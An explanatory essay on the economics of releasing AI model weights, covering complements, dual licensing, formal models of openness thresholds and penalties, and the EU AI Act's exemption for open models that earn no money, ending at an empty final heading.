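# How open-source exemptions shape developers' incentives over releasing model weights

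## Why developers publish or withhold model weights

A large AI model is stored as a very big file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. The company that paid for the training can keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, or it can post them for anyone to download. Lawmakers in several places have created open-source exemptions, which spare developers some legal duties if their model or software counts as open. Some exemptions also have a monetisation condition, so a developer who earns money from the model loses the exemption.

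The effect of an open-source exemption on a developer's decision depends on what the developer would gain or lose by publishing weights without it. Economists explained most of these incentives for ordinary software more than twenty years ago, and their reasoning applies to weights with a few changes.

### From hosted service to full release

A closed model is available only through its developer's own service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, even if the licence restricts their use. An open-source model must have a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it, and stricter definitions also require the training code and data. Most models that people call open source are only open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Meta publishes the weights and the code for running them, but it withholds the training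 code and restricts use in the licence.

The table below follows the Safety Report's seven levels of access. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a Swiss model family near the open end of this scale. Its developers released the weights and code under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, and trained the models only on publicly available datasets, but users must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading the weights.

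| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model through the developer's service | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
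| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer trained it | BLOOM |
| Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | All of this for any purpose | Apertus 1.5 comes close |

Model weights are of little use to people who lack the hardware to run them. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it recommended running the model on a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models run on. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare analysis of open releases, uses this example to distinguish "downloadable" from "usable". The distinction matters commercially because most people who want to use a model of that size will have to rent access to it.

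### Why publication is final

Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users. But as the Safety Report notes, nobody can recall the copies people already have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight releases as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't undo the release.

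With a hosted model, the developer can raise the price, patch a fault for every user at once, or cut off a customer who abuses the service. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control over the copies and can no longer see who is using the model or for what.

Developers can choose how soon after announcing a model they release its weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* counts 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and its release of the largest version. Moonshot opened a hosted service for Kimi K3 immediately and posted the weights eleven days later. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models were available to download on the day they were announced.

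### How firms profit from what they give away

Lerner and Tirole's *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002) argues that a company gains by releasing its code when it expects the release to raise its profit on a complement by more than it would have earned from selling the code. A complement is a product that sells better when another becomes cheaper. Intel is one of the paper's examples of a firm with a complement to sell. A personal computer needs both a processor and an operating system, so Intel would earn more if Linux, which is free, displaced Windows. The incentive to publish is therefore strongest for a firm that is too small to compete in the market for the code, or that has fallen far behind the leader, because it has few sales to lose.

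In AI the complements are mostly chips and cloud computing. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever more people run their own models. According to the law professor Chinmayi Sharma in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to draw customers to Alibaba Cloud. The cloud unit's AI revenue helps justify roughly $17 billion a year of new infrastructure. Sharma traces Meta's return on releasing weights to its advertising business. That link is looser because a cloud company can bill for each hour a customer runs a model, whereas an advertising company has to hope that cheaper and better AI eventually improves the products around its advertisements.

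A firm can also sell hosting or support for what it gives away. Red Hat built a business on packaging Linux and charging for technical help. Alibaba charges companies to run Qwen on its servers, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. But a competitor can host the same software or model without having paid to develop it. Lerner and Tirole expected this kind of free-riding to keep corporate spending on open source modest, unless the firms that benefited formed a consortium.

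The database company Redis, for example, distributed its software under a permissive licence for years. In March 2024 Redis (2024) said in *Redis Adopts Dual Source-Available Licensing* that the largest cloud providers were handling most commercial sales of the software and would have to agree terms with the company before hosting future versions. The new licences did not apply to versions already released. Eight days later the Linux Foundation (2024) announced Valkey, a rival project that continued from Redis 7.2.4 under the old licence.

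Rowan Trollope, the chief executive of Redis, wrote a year later that the change had achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own version, but that it had hurt relations with the people who used and improved the software (Trollope (2025), in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*). Redis went back to offering a recognised open-source licence as one option. HashiCorp had also tightened its licence for similar reasons, and named eight other companies that had adopted restrictive terms.

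A developer of open weights faces the same risk but has one advantage. Volunteers and competitors can keep improving old code a patch at a time, but a successor to an old model needs a new training run, and the Safety Report puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. So a developer that closes its next model probably keeps more of its market than Redis did. Sharma makes a related point that the dependence of countries adopting Chinese models comes much more from needing the next release than from the weights they have already downloaded.

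Developers use dual licensing to try to charge large hosts from the outset. They offer the same product on two sets of terms, free for most users and paid for businesses the free terms exclude. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Sharma adds that Moonshot's revenue from its own paid API has reportedly tripled since the release.

Other developers publish some models and keep others closed, instead of setting different terms for different customers. OpenAI publishes its gpt-oss models but keeps its flagship models closed, and Google also publishes weaker models than the ones it keeps closed. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) find that across the industry, better-performing models have a higher share of closed components, and that in each generation the closed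 models outperform the open ones. A developer loses few sales by giving away a small model as long as customers with demanding work still need the large one.

A developer can also profit from releasing weights if the release lowers another firm's prices. *Open Sourcing as a Profit-Maximizing Strategy for Downstream Firms* describes how Facebook, which had been buying proprietary hardware designs from suppliers, launched the Open Compute Project in 2011 to create open substitutes. Any firm that buys AI models, or competes with firms that sell them, has a similar motive to make good models free.

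It is less clear how well this works against the leading AI companies. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), an open release commoditizes the price per token, the unit of text providers bill for. Yet users have kept paying several times the open-model price for closed models, partly because switching is costly and partly because some buyers want a supplier they can hold accountable. Use of both open and closed models grew after DeepSeek's release.

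Reputation is the hardest return to measure. Lerner and Tirole argue that programmers put in more effort when peers and future employers can see who did what. They add that firms know this visibility attracts talent, though it also helps competitors poach staff. In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, reputation plays a large role, replacing the fees that the developer of an open model can no longer charge.

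### The decision rule

These considerations fit into one inequality. Compared with keeping the model closed, a developer gains by publishing when

**B + R > S + K + L**

Here *B* is the indirect gain from publishing, through channels such as complements, hosting, support and reputation. *R* is what the developer saves in compliance cost, delay and legal risk by qualifying for an exemption. On the other side, *S* is the direct revenue the developer gives up, minus what it would have cost to serve those customers. *K* is the cost of preparing the release, including documentation and safety testing, and *L* is the expected liability for what other people do with the model. *S* should also include some future sales, since Xu and colleagues point out that published tools and configurations can make it easier for customers to move to a competing model later. Lerner and Tirole's second condition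 is the special case in which *R*, *K* and *L* are all zero.

Without relief, the shortfall is *X* = *S + K + L − B*. If *X* is negative, the developer publishes anyway and the relief is a windfall. If *X* is larger than *R*, the developer keeps the model closed and the exemption has no effect on it. The exemption changes the decision only when *X* lies between zero and *R*, so its effect depends heavily on the size of *R*.

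*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems and models into compliance with the EU AI Act. This is a high estimate of *R* because it covers compliance in general, while an open-source exemption removes only some of the duties. However, it excludes the value of avoiding delay and legal risk, which nobody has measured well.

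Suppose a firm of twenty people has built a language model for Nordic languages. Selling access would bring in €900,000 over the model's life. If the firm publishes the weights instead, it expects €600,000 from hosting and supporting the model and €200,000 from contracts won through its improved reputation. Preparing the release would cost €100,000, and the firm puts its expected liability at €50,000. Publishing would therefore net €650,000, which is €250,000 less than selling access. An exemption worth €400,000 to the firm would put publishing €150,000 ahead, but with one worth €200,000 the firm would still do better by keeping the model closed.

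Suppose a frontier developer would earn €500 million from paid access to its best model if it withheld the weights. Publishing them would forgo that revenue and bring €60 million in indirect gains, against €5 million in release costs and €20 million in expected liability, leaving a shortfall of €465 million. Even if the exemption were worth €10 million, twenty-five times the estimate above, it would cover only about 2% of that shortfall. No plausible exemption from paperwork would persuade this developer to publish its best model, although one might well affect what it does with a smaller or older model that has stopped selling.

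The inequality leaves out the fact that publication is final. Suppose the small firm does not know how well its model will sell, and publishing is equally likely to lose it €300,000 or €1.5 million in revenue. The average loss is still €900,000, so publishing now is still worth €150,000 on average. But the firm could sell access for a year and publish only if sales disappoint. Publishing would then be worth €750,000, so at even odds the plan is worth €375,000 before the cost of waiting. The firm should wait unless the delay costs more than the €225,000 difference. Relief that just covers the shortfall may therefore be too small to bring about a release while the developer is still unsure what its model is worth.

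### Who can afford a monetisation condition

Under the exemption as described so far, the small firm could take the relief and still charge for hosting and support. A monetisation condition, such as the one in the EU AI Act, rules this out. According to Qiu and colleagues' summary, open-source products that earn money cannot use the Act's exemption.

*B* is the sum of the money that comes from the model itself, *B_m*, and the gains that arise elsewhere, *B_e*. A developer who wants to publish must now give up either the relief or the right to charge for the model. It will prefer the relief only if *R* is greater than *B_m*.

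For the Nordic-language firm, *B_m* is €600,000 and *R* is €400,000, so it would rather keep charging. But without relief, it would be €250,000 worse off than with a closed model, so it again keeps the model closed. A hardware maker with the same model also has €800,000 in indirect gains, but all of them come from selling more chips. The table shows each firm's result in thousands of euros, relative to keeping the model closed.

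| | Firm that sells hosting and support | Firm that sells chips |
|---|---|---|
| Publish with relief, no monetisation condition | +150 | +150 |
| Publish and charge, forgoing the relief | −250 | −250 |
| Publish without charging, taking the relief | −450 | +150 |

Only the chip maker publishes under a monetisation condition, even though both firms have the same model and costs and the public would get the same weights from either. The condition removes income that would have helped to pay for openness, but only for firms that depend on that income. A chip maker, an advertising company, or a university laboratory that never meant to sell anything can go without it.

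There is still a reasonable case for the condition, because a legislature may want to spare hobbyists and researchers while holding businesses to the full rules, and a business that earns money from a model can usually pay for some compliance. But where a developer's money comes from is a poor guide to how much it has. A company with billions in advertising revenue may meet the condition when a start-up that lives on support contracts does not. Cloud companies are hard to classify, because a customer who rents a server to run a free model is paying for both at once. Whether that counts as earning money from the model depends on how the legislature words the condition.

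### Telling arbitrage from an intended response

Once regulatory relief is worth money, some developers will look for the cheapest way to qualify for it. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) quotes the legal scholar Victor Fleischer, who defines it as manipulating a deal's structure to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its regulatory treatment. A company can move its business under another country's law, or it can stay where it is and arrange to fall into a different legal category, as the internet radio company Pandora did when it bought a terrestrial radio station in order to pay lower royalties. Openness exemptions invite the second approach, in which an AI developer changes the form of a release to fall under a lighter rule without reducing the risk the rule addresses.

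A developer who publishes model weights because of an exemption is not necessarily gaming the AI Act. Yew and colleagues count conduct as gaming if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent, and benefits the developer. An honest response to an incentive also complies with the letter of the law and benefits the developer, so only the law's intent can distinguish it from gaming.

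Suppose a rule exempts open developers from writing documentation for downstream developers, the people and firms that adapt a model or build it into products. The reasoning is that downstream developers can examine an open model themselves. A developer who publishes usable weights under a free licence makes this possible, so the rule works as intended even if the developer only wanted to avoid writing documentation. Another developer might claim the same exemption after posting the weights under a licence that forbids testing, which would leave downstream developers knowing no more than before. If the exemption also requires that developers not monetise the model, a developer could get around this by no longer charging for the model and instead charging for a support contract that every user has to sign.

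Real cases will be harder to sort because a law can have more than one aim. Yew and colleagues describe the AI Act as intended both to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer who publishes a powerful model with full documentation and no restrictions does what an openness exemption encourages, but may still make the public less safe. That would be a fault in the exemption itself, and requiring more openness to qualify would not fix it, because this developer would meet any such requirement.

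## A formal model of openness thresholds and penalties

A legislature that writes an open-source exemption has to decide how open a model must be to qualify and how much a developer loses by falling short. The decision rule *B + R > S + K + L* treats publication as a yes-or-no choice. Qiu and colleagues let openness vary by degrees and work out how a developer would respond to different thresholds and penalties. They add regulation to *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which models how the maker of a general-purpose model and a firm that specialises it bargain over revenue. A version of their paper appeared at NeurIPS as *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025).

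### Players and moves

The game has two players. The developer already owns a general-purpose model with performance α0. The adapter is a downstream developer that fine-tunes the model, which means training it further for a particular job, and sells the result. Play goes in this order:

1. The regulator announces an openness threshold θ, between 0 and 1, and a penalty p for models that fall below it.
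2. The developer and the adapter bargain over δ, the developer's share of the revenue.
3. The developer chooses the model's openness, ω. At 1, every component is public and anyone may use it for anything. Near 0 the model is closed, and at exactly 0 the developer does not release it at all.
4. The adapter improves the model from α0 to a final performance α1, and the product brings in revenue equal to α1.

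The penalty represents whatever the developer of a closed model spends because of rules that exempt open models, and it need not be a fine. It therefore has the same role in the decision rule as *R*, the value of the relief.

The developer's profit is

**U_G = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α1 − α0ω − cα1(1 − ω) − p**

where it pays p only if ω is below θ. The bracket holds what the developer earns. The reputational gain from openness, ε, gradually replaces the negotiated share δ as the model opens. The developer pays α0ω to document the model and manage the risks of releasing it, so a better model costs more to release. Running the model costs c per unit of performance, and the developer carries less of that cost as users begin to host the model themselves.

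The adapter's profit is

**U_D = [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α1 − (α1 − α0)²/ω − cα1ω**

The adapter keeps the revenue that the developer does not take and pays the remaining running costs. The middle term, the cost of improving the model, grows with the square of the improvement. Because this term is divided by ω, it becomes very large when the model is nearly closed.

Since the adapter moves last, the solution starts there. One more unit of performance earns the adapter 1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω after running costs, and costs it 2(α1 − α0)/ω. It keeps improving the model until these are equal, which gives

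**α1 = α0 + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2**

Openness encourages the adapter to improve the model because it makes improvements cheaper and lets the adapter keep more of what those improvements earn. The size of the improvement does not depend on α0. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.01, a model at openness 0.5 gains about 0.19 in performance. That nearly triples the performance of a model that starts at 0.1, but adds less than a fifth to one that starts at 1.

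### When the developer opens the model

The developer can stay closed and pay the penalty, or open the model just far enough to reach the threshold. Qiu and colleagues give this formula for the penalty at which it is indifferent:

**p = θ(δ + α0/α1 − ε − c)α1**

A developer complies with a given threshold if the penalty is larger than this and stays closed if it is smaller. The required penalty rises with the release cost and the share of revenue the developer would give up, and falls with reputational gains and savings on hosting.

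The formula has a flaw, however. Its derivation uses the same α1 whether the model is open or closed, yet the adapter can hardly improve a closed model, whose final performance is therefore about α0. The closed developer gets credit for revenue from improvements that happen only if it opens up. Taking that revenue out gives

**p = θ(δ + α0/α1 − ε − c)α1 − (δ − c)(α1 − α0)**

Suppose that δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01. This example holds δ fixed to make the developer's choice easier to follow, although in the paper the two firms renegotiate it whenever the rules change. If a weak model with α0 = 0.1 stays closed, its developer earns (0.5 − 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.049. If the developer opens it to a threshold of 0.2, the adapter raises its performance to 0.1598. The developer's revenue and reputational gain come to 43% of that, or 0.0687. Subtracting 0.0200 for the release and 0.0013 for hosting leaves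 0.0474. A penalty of 0.0016, about 3% of the closed profit, is therefore enough to make the developer open the model.

| Model | Threshold θ | Final performance if opened | Profit if closed, before penalty | Profit if opened | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (α0 = 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.049 | 0.0474 | 0.0016 (3% of closed profit) |
| Weak (α0 = 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.049 | 0.0416 | 0.0074 (15%) |
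| Strong (α0 = 1) | 0.2 | 1.060 | 0.490 | 0.247 | 0.243 (50%) |
| Strong (α0 = 1) | 0.5 | 1.186 | 0.490 | −0.120 | No penalty is enough |

Without the correction, the four penalties would come out at 63%, 201%, 56% and 143% of the closed profit.

The strong model's developer would lose money by opening it to 0.5. It would rather pay any penalty up to 0.49, its entire profit from keeping the model closed, and it withdraws the model if the penalty is higher. The same is true for any threshold above about 0.40, whereas the weak model's developer could still make a profit with a threshold just below 0.94. If α0 is below about 0.094, the developer partly opens the model even without a penalty, because the adapter's improvements earn it more than opening costs.

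For the frontier developer with €500 million in paid access, half the closed profit would be about €250 million, or roughly 25 times the €10 million of relief considered earlier.

Much of the gap between weak and strong models comes from the assumed release cost. Opening the strong model a fifth of the way costs its developer 0.2, or 41% of its closed profit, which seems far too much for documentation and safety testing. If releasing a model cost nothing, a penalty of 9% would be enough to make the strong model's developer open it at a threshold of 0.2, and 23% would be enough at 0.5. The weak model's developer would need no penalty at either threshold. Strong models therefore probably take more pressure to open than weak ones, but the formal model gives little reason to think that penalties can't induce their developers to open them.

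### Who gains and who loses

With a weak model, a penalty can leave both firms better off. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, α0 and ε are both 0.1 and c is 0.05. Without regulation, the firms negotiate a share of 0.53 for the developer, the model stays closed, and each firm earns about 0.048. A threshold of 0.6 with a penalty of 0.05 leads the developer to open the model, and its share rises to 0.97. Final performance rises from 0.10 to 0.27. The developer's profit increases to 0.058 and the adapter's to 0.109.

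The two firms need a regulator to reach a deal they both prefer, because the developer chooses how open to be after they have agreed on the share. With a share of 0.97 and no penalty, the developer would earn 0.092 by keeping the model closed and only 0.058 by opening it. It would close the model and leave the adapter with 0.003, so the adapter would never agree to that share. A penalty of 0.05 cuts the closed profit to 0.042, which makes the developer's promise to open the model believable. A contract that bound the developer to publish would have the same effect. The case for regulation here therefore depends on such contracts being hard to write, as they might be when a model has thousands of adapters who have never met its developer.

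With a strong model, compliance moves profit from the developer to the adapter. Qiu and colleagues point to Meta, which gave up licence fees on Llama while other groups cheaply adapted it into the chatbots Vicuna and Alpaca. Meta did this without facing a penalty, so the example illustrates the transfer but not the effect of a rule. In the worked example, raising the strong model's openness to 0.2 lowers the developer's profit by 0.243 and raises the adapter's by only 0.116. Their combined profit falls because the release cost of 0.2 is larger than the value of the adapter's improvements.

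If the penalty is too small relative to the threshold, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. The adapter still can't improve the model, and it bears part of the penalty through renegotiation. Qiu and colleagues call this a deadweight loss, a cost that benefits nobody. That is right only if the payment produces nothing of value. If p represents spending on documentation or safety tests, the public may benefit, and neither profit function includes that benefit.

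The developer withdraws when both the threshold and the penalty are too high, which Qiu and colleagues count as the worst outcome because neither firm earns anything. They define the boundary by when the adapter would give up, ω > (1 − δ)/(c − δ). Going by the adapter's profit function, this condition can matter only if c is above 1, meaning that running the product costs more than it earns. The paper's plots keep c at 0.5 or below. In those cases the developer, rather than the adapter, withdraws once the penalty exceeds its profit from keeping the model closed and opening the model would lose money.

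### The case for graduated penalties

Qiu and colleagues recommend scaling the penalty to characteristics of the model, such as its starting performance or operating costs. At a threshold of 0.2, a flat penalty of 0.05 is about thirty times the penalty needed to get the weak developer to open its model, yet the strong developer can pay it as a business expense out of a profit of 0.49 and carry on. They also advise regulators to focus enforcement on thresholds that developers might actually meet, since auditing a model's openness achieves little if its developer was never going to comply.

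A single large penalty might be simpler than a graduated one, and in the worked example a flat penalty of 0.25 would open both models at a threshold of 0.2 without either developer ever paying it. The case for a graduated penalty therefore rests on firms that can't comply. A small developer, for example, may have built its product on licensed material that it has no right to publish. A penalty of 0.25 is five times the weak model's closed profit and would drive that developer out of business. The developer would survive a penalty of half its closed profit, and the same proportion would still be just enough to open the strong model.

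Regulators would also need a way to measure performance. Qiu and colleagues mention composite scores, tests for particular fields and weighted averages of capabilities. Developers would have a reason to score badly on whichever measure a law used.

A more serious problem is that graduation makes relief worth most to the developers of the most capable models. If published weights can cause harm, those may be the models a regulator least wants published.

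### What the model leaves out

Misuse does not appear in either firm's profit, and the regulator has no safety objective. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more openness and better performance are generally good. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* counts harm from misuse, but it compares release policies without an openness threshold.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) add safety to the same kind of game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* and find that a weak safety standard imposed only on adapters can make products less safe. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, the developer and adapter split revenue equally, and each pays half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds one unit, for a total of 2, and the developer makes 1.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the adapter to bring the product's total safety to at least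 1.6. If the developer adds nothing, the adapter must supply all 1.6, and the developer makes 1.6 at no cost. The developer therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

In a numerical example with three adapters, or downstream developers, Laufer and colleagues find that a safety standard for adapters alone lowers safety in two of the three uses. Adding a standard for the original developer avoids this drop. An open-source exemption would have the same structure as the adapters-only standard if it lifted safety duties from the original developer and left them on adapters. The exemption would matter less if it lifted only paperwork duties.

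Another weakness of the formal model is that it reduces openness to a single number. An appendix to Qiu and colleagues' paper scores models by the share of their components that are fully closed, which puts Llama 3 at 80% and GPT-4 at 82%. Yet anyone can download Llama 3's weights, while OpenAI has never published GPT-4's. That difference probably matters more to someone adapting a model than all the other components together.

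Other frameworks divide openness into parts. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) list eight components, including computing power, data, source code and weights. Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) uses three dimensions: what the developer publishes, what others may do with it, and how people organise development and maintenance. If a law set its threshold on a total score, a developer could meet it by publishing whatever cost it least to release and withholding the weights. Qiu and colleagues themselves suggest that a measure with several dimensions might work better.

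The same appendix also weakens the evidence that developers keep their best models closed. It lists Gemma 2 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as closed, although anyone can download both. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best closed model in the list scored 87.3% and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.2%. DeepSeek-V3 came out six months after the closed model, but a regulator still could not infer from these scores that strong models stay closed.

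The model also leaves little room for gains from complementary products. The reputational gain ε cannot exceed 1, which caps it at the revenue of the finished product. Without a penalty, the strong developer in the worked example would publish everything only if ε were about 0.997. A chip maker's gains from a free model could exceed the cap, because they come from hardware sales. The results therefore fit a company that earns its revenue from its models better than they fit Nvidia or Alibaba.

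The game also ends after one release. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, use Hugging Face data to estimate a model of successive releases, in which a developer improves its next AI model by learning from what others do with its current open one. Their preliminary estimates put the short-term benefits of openness at less than half of its immediate costs, so they conclude that developers must expect large benefits later. But they infer this long-run value by setting the cost of openness to match the choices developers made, then working out how much of those choices short-term revenue can explain. The remainder could also include extra sales of chips or cloud computing. If the estimates are roughly right, though, a regulator who relied on the one-release model would overestimate the penalty needed to get a developer to open its model.

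Finally, Qiu and colleagues' game has no monetisation condition, so a developer that opens its model to 0.2 qualifies for relief while keeping 80% of its negotiated share. If qualifying meant giving up all of this revenue, the weak model's developer would gain only about 0.006 in reputation from a release that cost it 0.02. It would keep the model closed at penalties up to 0.049 and leave the market above that. When the same developer could keep charging, a penalty of only 3% of its profit was enough to make it open the model.

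### How developers reprice under a mandate

In Qiu and colleagues' analysis, a developer can respond to a rule by changing how open its model is, but it negotiates its share of the revenue beforehand. Xu and colleagues let the developer change its fee as well. Their incumbent sells access to a downstream developer for two periods, and a rival arrives in the second. Publishing more of the incumbent's model makes it easier for the downstream developer to adapt that model, but also to switch to the rival's. Experience with the incumbent's model discourages switching, because the more the downstream developer has used it, the lower the cost of staying.

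The incumbent's best strategy depends on how much this experience matters:

- When it matters little, the incumbent opens the model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer go in the second period. Xu and colleagues call this Harvest.
- When it matters somewhat more, the incumbent keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the customer stays. This is Defend.
- When it matters a great deal, the incumbent charges a low fee and opens the model further than under Defend. The customer then uses the model heavily and builds up enough experience to stay. This is Dominate.

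A law that requires full openness changes nothing under Harvest. Under Defend, the incumbent opens its model fully without changing its fee, and total welfare rises. Under Dominate, the law removes the reason for the low fee, because customers with a fully open model will leave for the rival anyway. The incumbent therefore raises its fee to earn what it can in the first period. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if the harm from the higher fee outweighs the benefit of easier adaptation later.

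In one of their numerical illustrations, the fee jumps from 0.5 to 2.5. If the strength of learning from experience is 0.26, their formulas imply that the customer's investment in adapting the model falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. Total welfare falls by about 3%. If the learning strength is 0.24, the fee jumps by the same amount, but the mandate raises welfare by 15%.

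In this illustration, the trap lowers welfare only when learning strength is between about 0.257 and 0.267, a small part of the full range of 0 to 0.267. Xu and colleagues also find that the trap can disappear if customers can carry their experience over to the rival's model. The trap justifies checking what happens to fees after a mandate, but it is a weak reason to oppose openness requirements in general.

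A developer can turn down an exemption, but not a mandate. At a learning strength of 0.26, moving to full openness would cost the incumbent about 18% of its profit, so an exemption that required full openness could cause the same trap only if the relief were worth more than that. A monetisation condition would stop the incumbent from raising its fee, but only by forbidding the fee, its sole source of revenue in this model.

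Subsidizing customers' use of AI models can prompt the same response. In another illustration, the government pays customers 0.5 for each unit of use. Over a narrow range of learning strengths, the incumbent then raises its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and makes the model less open, so the customer pays more per unit than before the subsidy.

### When a release changes the regulator's best rule

In all of these models, the regulator sets a rule and keeps it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, simulate a regulator that chooses again after every model release. They find that even a new model that nobody ends up using can change the regulator's choice.

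In the simulation, two parties, Alice and Bob, each pick an AI model to act for them in bargaining, trade or persuasion. The regulator aims for either the fairest or the most efficient result, and sets conditions such as whether the parties can exchange messages, how many rounds they have and what they know about each other. The payoffs come from an existing dataset of about 80,000 games among 13 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Shapira and colleagues took every set of two or more of these models, added each remaining model in turn, and recalculated the parties' choices and the regulator's best rule. This gave 53,079 simulated releases for each combination of game and regulatory aim.

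In one bargaining case, four models are available and the regulator wants fairness. Under its chosen rules, Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50, and fairness is a perfect 1.000. Alice then releases Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, Bob's payoff would drop to 0.40, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator avoids this by changing the rules so that each side knows how much the other loses from delay, which brings fairness to 0.990. Neither party then uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its release has still raised Alice's payoff to 0.52 and lowered Bob's to 0.46.

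Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. Many releases help one party and hurt the other, and in some settings up to about 30% of these fit the pattern. For 43% to 53% of all releases, the regulator's old rule was no longer its best one after the release.

Giving the regulator the power to ban one model made the effect more common. When the regulator sought fairness, the share rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining and from 12.8% to 23.3% in trade. When it sought efficiency, the share rose from 18.3% to 35.7% in persuasion. With this power, the regulator's best combination of rules and bans can change more after a release. The share falls again once the regulator can ban enough models.

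These percentages include every case where the two payoffs move in opposite directions, even when the party that released the model loses, so they do not measure how often a company could manipulate a regulator on purpose. Shapira and colleagues also add models without considering whether anyone would pay to develop them, and their simulated regulator knows every payoff and can rewrite the rules freely. Real legislatures take years to amend a statute, so they are much harder to manipulate this way. But an agency that can update an openness threshold by itself would be closer to the simulated regulator.

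The simulation also treats downloadable models the same as models available only through an API. Since nobody can recall published weights, banning an open-weight model may not remove the threat that made the regulator change its rules.

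## The EU AI Act's exemption for open models that earn no money

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has an exemption for open models much like the one in Qiu and colleagues' game, but with two limits the game leaves out. Developers can lose the exemption by earning money from the model, and they always lose it if the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

The exemption covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many other firms' products. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission normally puts a model in this category if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of training text. A model with 8 billion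 weights trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 9.6 × 10^22 operations, which is just below the threshold, so its developer would normally have no obligations under these rules. The exemption doesn't cover models in the systemic-risk category, which starts at 10^25 operations, so it matters mainly to developers whose models fall between the two figures.

The Act also exempts open-source AI systems, meaning finished products that contain a model. But as Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, this exemption does not cover high-risk systems, banned practices, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. It therefore covers only products that would have no duties under the Act anyway.

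### Which duties it lifts

The exemption for models is in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). The Commission's online edition of the Act has the main provision under *Article 53* and much of the reasoning under *Recital 103* and *Recital 104*. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but cannot impose duties by themselves.

The table extends a comparison in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a guide to the rules by the law firm Slaughter and May.

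| Duty | Open model that qualifies | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Lifted | Applies |
| Information for downstream developers | Lifted | Applies |
| Authorised representative, for developers outside the EU | Lifted | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Risk evaluation and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Does not apply | Applies |

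The technical documentation describes the model's architecture, how the developer trained and tested it, what data it used, and how much computing power and energy the training took. The developer must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, on request. Downstream developers get a separate set of documents about the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and the origin of its training data. The Commission says in its published FAQ that developers must supply these documents without waiting for a request.

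A developer based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model. The exemption also removes this requirement, so it benefits a Chinese or American company more than a French one.

Every developer must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for detecting and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. Lawmakers explained in Recital 104 that they kept these two duties because releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

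Lawmakers gave two reasons in Recital 102 for lifting the other duties. Open models can help research and economic growth, and a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage has already made the model transparent. The transparency argument is fairly strong for the downstream documents, because a downstream developer can test an open model directly. It is weaker for the regulators' file, because nobody can tell from the weights how much energy the training used or where the data came from.

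### What the relief is worth

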